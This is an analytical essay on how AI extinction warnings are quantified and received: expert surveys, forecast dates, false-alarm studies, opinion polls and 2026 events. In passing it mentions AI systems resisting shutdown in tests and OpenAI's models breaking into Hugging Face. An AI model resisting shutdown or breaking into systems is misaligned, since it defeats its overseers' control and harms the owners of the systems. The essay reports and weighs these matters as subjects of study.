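A p(doom) is about as short as a forecast can get. Journalists who want one for experts in general usually turn to a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey ran in October 2023.

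For one question, the researchers had to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Each person also got one of three questions that dealt more directly with the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

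| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for extinction from loss of control was twice as high. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did something similar when they rated a flood caused by an earthquake as more probable than a flood from any cause.

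A small shift in answers was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. People like round numbers, and many of these researchers answered exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The median therefore jumped from one to the other when the share answering at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%.

The choice of average matters even more. Kestin and Soares note that the mean answer to the question about AI advances in general was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist could therefore have honestly reported experts' p(doom) as 5%, 9%, 10% or 16%.

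Question wording also affected the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked the other half for the probability in given years. The 50% point was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. With both methods combined, the forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

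Gizmodo reported the result under the headline *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The headline left out "disempowerment", which covers futures in which people survive without power. The article then opened with AI becoming uncontrollable and gave that a 5% chance, but the question with that wording had a median of 10%. The 5% came from the other questions.

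The survey's earlier 2022 edition had already produced a slogan. The technology critic Tristan Harris told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in *Time* without the part about control. A critic quoted in Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) called it a factoid. The survey went to 4,271 people and 738 responded, but only 162 answered the question behind the claim, which the critic described as a response rate of 4%.

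That last objection is mistaken. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the survey assigns its extinction questions at random to keep the survey short, so the other respondents had not skipped this one. With 162 people chosen at random, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. A year later, 661 researchers answered the same question, and 51% gave at least 10%. Harris's number held up as a description of people who answer the survey, but his phrase "go extinct" was inaccurate because the question also included disempowerment. Grace agrees that this simplification can mislead.

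### Are the numbers only guesses?

Some researchers think the survey was slanted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about the framing of the questions and about AI Impacts' funding. Some of that funding comes from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 15% of those contacted responded, and that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Her last point is strong, because people who have hardly thought about extinction are unlikely to have joined a survey to warn about it.

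Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more basic objection. They accept that researchers sincerely believe their numbers and doubt that the numbers are worth anything. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go through the ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but there are no earlier cases of a species building superintelligence.
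- **A reliable theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.
- **A good record.** Forecasters who do well at predicting elections may have no special skill at predicting extinction, and their scores would not reveal it if they exaggerated rare dangers.

Two imaginary forecasters illustrate the problem with scores. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that it never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second.

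In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction from AI, and still disagreed. The median AI expert ended at a 3% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave something close to zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, offers one possible explanation, which is that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. The survey does not settle whether more exposure would reduce the disagreement, and the tournament suggests that it might not.

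The form of a question can greatly change the answer. Grace describes an experiment in which researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for extinction risks in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. She doubts that this affects her survey, since someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of person can give both answers.

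Grace's best reply is that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to leave AI alone also depends on a guess about the danger, usually an unstated one. She adds that the survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This seems right. A median of 5% is good evidence that concern is widespread in the field, but it is very weak evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, so it can't settle how much a government should spend to reduce the risk.

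Individuals' p(doom) figures are also hard to compare. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks well-known people from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the top to Yann LeCun, who thinks AI doom is less likely than an asteroid. Reference points placed among them, such as the roughly 17% risk from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, make the numbers vivid. But PauseAI admits that the people on its list define doom differently and often give no time frame.

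Some of the numbers also include a guess about politics. According to the list, PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, bases most of his estimated chance of survival on the possibility that people will pause AI development. Someone who agreed with him about how dangerous the technology is but was more hopeful about a pause could report a much lower p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor add that, among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

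### The year in "AI 2027"

The title of the scenario *AI 2027* gives a precise year but no probability. It used the group's most likely single year for AGI, but even Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a later median when the scenario came out in April 2025. That means he thought it at least as likely as not that 2027 would end without AGI.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their forecast dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Later that year, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again and that it was somewhat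 more confident in them.

AI Productivity described the milestone as "AI replaces coders", which again simplifies it slightly. The definition requires only that a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, and that could be true even if the company kept every engineer.

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, so these revisions count in the group's favour, but the title can't change with them. As of early December 2026, the year in the title has not begun, and the superhuman coder in the story doesn't appear until March 2027. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, many people will say that the forecast failed, although its authors had always given that outcome a good chance. If AI does take over its own development that year, the title will make the forecast look more accurate than it was, judging by the authors' medians.

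### The price of a missed date

Rode and Fischbeck compare failed predictions to crying wolf, but they did not measure trust. Weather warnings provide better evidence because officials issue them often enough for researchers to compare places with many false alarms and places with few.

Around seven in ten American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Expected deaths were between 12% and 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. A 2015 study by Joseph Trainor and colleagues also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But people's impressions of how often their local warnings were wrong did not match the real rates, so something else about those counties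 may explain part of their behaviour.

The result for hurricanes was milder. In 1996 officials on the coast of the Carolinas ordered evacuations for Hurricane Bertha and, two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation for Bertha had kept people at home during Fran.

In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide each night, with advice from a computer, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. People trusted and followed the advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but modestly reducing false alarms made no clear difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led people to follow the advice more and make better decisions.

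So false alarms probably do reduce trust somewhat, but it is hard to say how much of this applies to AI. A resident of Oklahoma gets many warnings from a single agency and finds out within an hour whether each was right. Warnings about AI come from many people, and the dates they give are years apart. The public might blame everyone who gave a warning for one person's mistake, or might forget the date before it arrives.

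How much a missed date should lower belief in a danger depends on the probability attached to that date. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and a forecaster says that, if it is real, it has a 50% chance of striking within ten years. Out of 100 such cases, the danger is imaginary in 50, and in another 25 it is real but doesn't strike within ten years. If ten years pass and it hasn't struck, 25 of the 75 remaining cases are real, so the reader's belief that the danger is real should fall from 50% to 33%. If the forecaster had said 95%, it should fall to about 5%.

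An expired date is always some evidence against the underlying risk, though it need not refute it, and a forecaster who sounded certain can't fairly dismiss it. When a slogan gives a year but no probability, the public can't tell how strong that evidence is. Arguments can outlast their dates. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and people who warn about AI still use his argument.

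Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to earn trust with smaller predictions that can be checked sooner, which AI forecasters can do fairly easily. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. The experts had very probably guessed too low, which is relevant to interpreting their median of 2050.

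### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Campaigners may leave out probabilities because they expect doubt to weaken the message. The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested in 2020 whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, and one of the experiments took place on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as the British unemployment figure, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little. Vague verbal statements caused most of the fall, and numerical ranges caused hardly any.

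Those were facts about the present. In 2019, Lauren Howe and colleagues tested predictions, which are closer to AI warnings. They showed a national sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Giving a best and worst case alongside the main estimate increased trust in the scientists, but the gain disappeared when the text added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

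So a forecaster with a range of dates for AGI can probably publish it without weakening the message, as the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both do. Extinction is a harder case, because an honest account would have to include Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody knows how to calculate the risk. That objection resembles the kind of admission that cancelled the benefit in Howe's experiment. It is also unclear how long any benefit would last outside the experiment, since people who pass on a forecast tend to leave out how reliable it is.

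### When people heed a warning

A forecast of disaster can also fail to come true because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the worst of the damage never happened. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without that agreement, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

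The ozone case is convincing because scientists understood the chemistry well enough to calculate what would otherwise have happened. The millennium bug is harder to judge. Programmers warned that computers would misread the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. But countries that had spent much less also had few problems, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the warnings were exaggerated.

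If governments halted the development of superintelligence, the result would look more like the millennium bug. Nobody has a tested model of what superintelligence would do, so Yudkowsky and Soares could say the halt had saved everyone, their critics could say there was never any danger, and the absence of a disaster would fit both accounts. Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating in advance what would invalidate a date, as the AI Futures Project now does by saying that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. They can also name signs that should appear even if people avoid the disaster, such as AI systems resisting shutdown in tests. Without such commitments, anyone could excuse any failed prediction by saying that people had heeded the warning.

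## Public reactions to extinction warnings outside the laboratory

It is hard to tell whether people heeded a widely publicized warning, because such warnings usually arrive along with other alarming news. Researchers did take good measurements around one of them, a television film about nuclear war.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, in which a nuclear attack destroys much of Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, while conservatives who believed in deterrence predicted hysteria. Doctors in an antinuclear group cleared their schedules for the next day, but the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

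For *Before and after The Day After* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran random telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear weapons or nuclear war, and it produced no new movement. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support.

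The film may not be the only cause of that. ABC interviewed Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, immediately afterwards, and the White House had planned for it. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, Reagan called the film propaganda but wrote that "we're going to take it over" by saying it showed why his policies had to continue.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to do something against it, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to help prevent a war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive.

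These results conflict less than they seem to. Polls in 1982 had already put support for a freeze as high as eight in ten, so the film had little room to increase it, whereas feelings and intentions could still change. The press had also been covering the film for weeks, so many of the people who answered the phone early that evening had already heard about it, while Schofield and Pavelchak took their first measurements before most of that coverage.

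Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the broadcast, which the researchers attribute to the publicity around it. Other news may have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days later. Answering a long questionnaire about nuclear war could also have made people think about it more.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the film raised the salience of nuclear war and mobilised the public. The study supports the claim about salience, but its only evidence of mobilisation is viewers' intentions. Crossen and colleagues looked for action and found no new movement. Viewers also tended to interpret the film to fit their existing views. Overpeck describes a news programme's interviews with two families, one in favour of deterrence and one in favour of disarmament. Both thought the film opposed deterrence, but one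 called it propaganda and the other called it a slap in the face for the complacent.

Writers later made much larger claims for the film. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, connects the film with "Reagan's Reversal", the president's turn towards better relations with the Soviet Union. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, says it "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Intondi (2024), in *The Power of Movies, Then and Now*, thinks the film and the freeze movement helped persuade Reagan to sign the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

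The film could have influenced Reagan without changing public opinion, so the surveys can't refute the claim that it did. Reagan watched it at Camp David more than a month before the public did. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 records that it left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the country needed a deterrent. He continued to insist on placing new American missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

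Several other events could also explain the later change. In November 1983 Soviet forces nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a real attack. Reagan's diary entry for 18 November describes a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war as "most sobering". Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. To credit the film, a historian would need to find a decision that Reagan changed because of it. Intondi also cites the fact that "we are all alive right now" as evidence of the film's success, but that might be true even if nobody had watched it.

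### What people searched for

Nobody seems to have measured an AI warning this carefully. Search records are one substitute, since people who hear about a danger often look it up. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the big events of 2023, including an open letter in March calling for a pause in AI development, the Center for AI Safety's statement in May and the British safety summit in November. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

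News of the suicides may well have reached people whom the extinction warnings had not, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Google Trends, the usual source for such comparisons, shows popularity relative to the highest point on the chart, so one large spike can make all earlier interest look small. People frightened by the 2023 statement might also have searched for Geoffrey Hinton rather than "AI extinction".

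The rise in searches for "AI regulation" could also have come from journalists and lobbyists responding to a different event. In the same week as the lawsuit, technology investors announced a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. The other words in the searches would help to show which event prompted them. A worried parent would probably add "children" or "ChatGPT", and a lobbyist might add the name of a bill.

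### Polls and their wording

The most useful polls repeat one question for years. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The Center for AI Safety released its statement the following month. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov found that the figure rose again between March and June 2025.

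If the 2023 statement made the public more afraid, the effect had worn off within six months. The comparison is imperfect because the April question was the last of three, and the earlier ones may have influenced the answers. But a lasting rise of ten points would probably have shown up in the results.

By September 2026, there was a political split that the overall trend did not show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the warnings frightened everyone who heard them, concern should have risen in both groups. Party loyalty probably explains part of the difference, since President Trump wants fast development and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause. That month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns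 are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

Small changes in wording can make the results in a series like this no longer comparable. In March 2026 YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race, but according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, the question was about "a technology", which could mean nuclear weapons or an engineered virus.

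Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of people who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. The rise coincided with prominent extinction warnings, but also with ChatGPT becoming widely used. Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, and people could have been thinking of their jobs or their children's homework.

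Different questions about extinction produce very different figures, even within a few months. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September poll on whether AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports another September poll, which Public First ran for Politico. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around early June.

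| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| At least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% | The Blaze |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

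Someone who puts the risk at 2% could sincerely be "very concerned" about it, since 2% is a high probability for human extinction. The 73% and 17% figures are therefore compatible, but campaigners and sceptics can each cite whichever suits them.

Answers about what to do depend just as much on how the question is asked. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether. Many people who choose a pause over continuing seem to prefer slowing down when that is an option.

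In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% named AI and also thought extinction likely, while another 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. So roughly one in 13 of the people who expected AI to end humanity put it among their top two issues, and most of those who ranked AI that high did not expect extinction.

Jain's title goes too far in saying that the 25% "don't care". They may expect extinction in 200 years, think that politicians can't prevent it, or have agreed with a pollster about something they had never considered. Asking them when they expect extinction and what they would give up to reduce the risk would help distinguish these explanations. Still, the survey is good evidence that people can believe a warning without it affecting their politics.

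### Who said what in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*, he started at OpenAI and joined Anthropic only in 2026. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) placed all three years at Anthropic.

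Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the posts at length. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

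Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it does what people want (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low.

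The two periods are easy to mix up. "The end of the decade" means about 2030, and "the next decade" runs to 2036. Coxon gave the earlier date when describing what his colleagues thought possible, but he gave no probability. The 10% figure was Hubinger's personal estimate for the longer period, so neither of them forecast a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

Fortune reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, about as many as watched *The Day After*. But X counts views, so the audience was probably smaller, and reading a post takes a few seconds, far less time than watching a film. Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

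Polls from before and after the posts show little change in general attitudes. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. If both polls had a margin of error of three points, the margin for the difference is about four, so the rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. The figure was 53% at the end of September. Neither question was about extinction, and the posts might have had more effect on views about that.

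Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to Coxon, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in the same month Dario Amodei and other leading figures had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that society might need the option of buying time. By giving up his job, Coxon may have made an old warning more convincing. The best way to find out would be to question the same people in August and September and record which of them had seen the posts.

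### Does doom sell the product?

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. In his view, companies that hope for trillion-dollar share sales need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and an AI that could wipe out civilisation could surely also handle routine tasks such as email. He points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

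In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that AI companies have imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that they gain authority from it as well as sales. In his account, they present AI as so brilliant that only its makers understand the danger, and journalists then treat those makers as the experts on it. He complains that hardly anyone asked how Coxon and Hubinger could know what they claimed.

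The newsletter Big Technology argues that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because politicians responded to the researchers with calls for hearings and pauses just as both companies were preparing to sell shares and needed to grow quickly. It accepts that whistleblowers can gain book deals and podcast appearances, though this doesn't make them wrong.

Big Technology makes a good argument that the warnings are not a deliberate plot to promote AI companies, since a company would be unlikely to promote itself by having an employee announce that it has no plan for its most dangerous product. But Serazio's argument doesn't require a plot, because the same warning could alarm voters and attract investors, and a company could benefit overall. His point about investment is weaker, since the money also followed the release of ChatGPT.

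Later events don't settle whether the marketing theory is right, either. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Delaying a share sale is expensive, which counts against the theory if safety was the real reason, but a company could also have financial reasons to wait. The public didn't seem impressed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% to 27% in a year. This distrust doesn't rule out the marketing theory, though, because people do buy things from companies they distrust.

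Researchers could test the effect on buyers by showing managers the same AI product with or without an extinction warning from its makers and asking what they would pay. Weekly sales would also be useful evidence if Anthropic's rose after 8 September and its rivals' didn't, although a new model released in the same weeks would make the comparison unreliable. To find out what companies intended, researchers would need the companies' internal messages, like those that lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to release.

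### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had earlier told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". She also describes a manifesto with a list of AI leaders to kill and an account of how AI would destroy humanity.

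Abrams argues that apocalyptic language may be making such violence worse. People who think the end is near may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply, and she sees the same pattern in the Islamic State and among some white supremacists. Her examples of such language include the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the promise and dangers of AI. In the trailer, a speaker says that some people who work on AI risk "don't expect their children to make it to high school".

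If Abrams's account is right, fear of extinction was very probably part of the suspect's motive. But we can't tell from one case whether warnings gave him that fear or he was already angry and found a reason in them, or what he would have done otherwise. Abrams also mentions Ted Kaczynski and the Zizians. Kaczynski's bombing campaign against industrial society lasted nearly 20 years and ended long before warnings about superintelligence reached a wide public. The Zizians are a cult-like group linked to six deaths, and their leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The dead included a landlord and a border patrol agent, so it isn't clear how much those killings had to do with AI.

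Fear of extinction is also far too common to predict violence. The 17% of American adults who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity amount to about 45 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. Warnings could still increase violence, however. If harsher language raised the average number of attacks by this group from one a year to three, violence would triple even though nearly everyone who heard the language behaved as before. The increase would be hard to detect, because about 8% of years would have three or more attacks by chance even if the average were still one.

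People who warn about extinction generally say they want laws and treaties. PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters rules out violence. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but he meant governments enforcing an international agreement. Violence by individuals also makes little sense on his and Soares's argument, because if everyone dies no matter who builds superintelligence, killing one executive does not reduce the danger. But a desperate person may not follow the argument that far, and "by lawful means" is the sort of condition people could drop when they retell a warning.

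Abrams wants companies to be sober and factual without hiding the risks. That advice is easier to follow in tone than in content. Hubinger gave a number and a time period and said that present models were low-risk, but he was still telling people that they might all die. He couldn't make that much less apocalyptic without misleading them. Many of Abrams's examples come from the heads of technology companies, including Altman, so campaigners couldn't fix the problem by moderating their own language.

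Evidence from the criminal case might show what the suspect had read, when he read it and what other grievances he had. Researchers could test the wider claim by counting threats against AI workers each week and checking whether they rise after prominent extinction warnings or after layoffs and disputes about data centres. They could also give people the same risk estimate in either apocalyptic or restrained language, then ask whether violence against AI companies is ever justified. Many more people would approve of an attack than would carry one out, but the experiment would show whether the wording affects approval.
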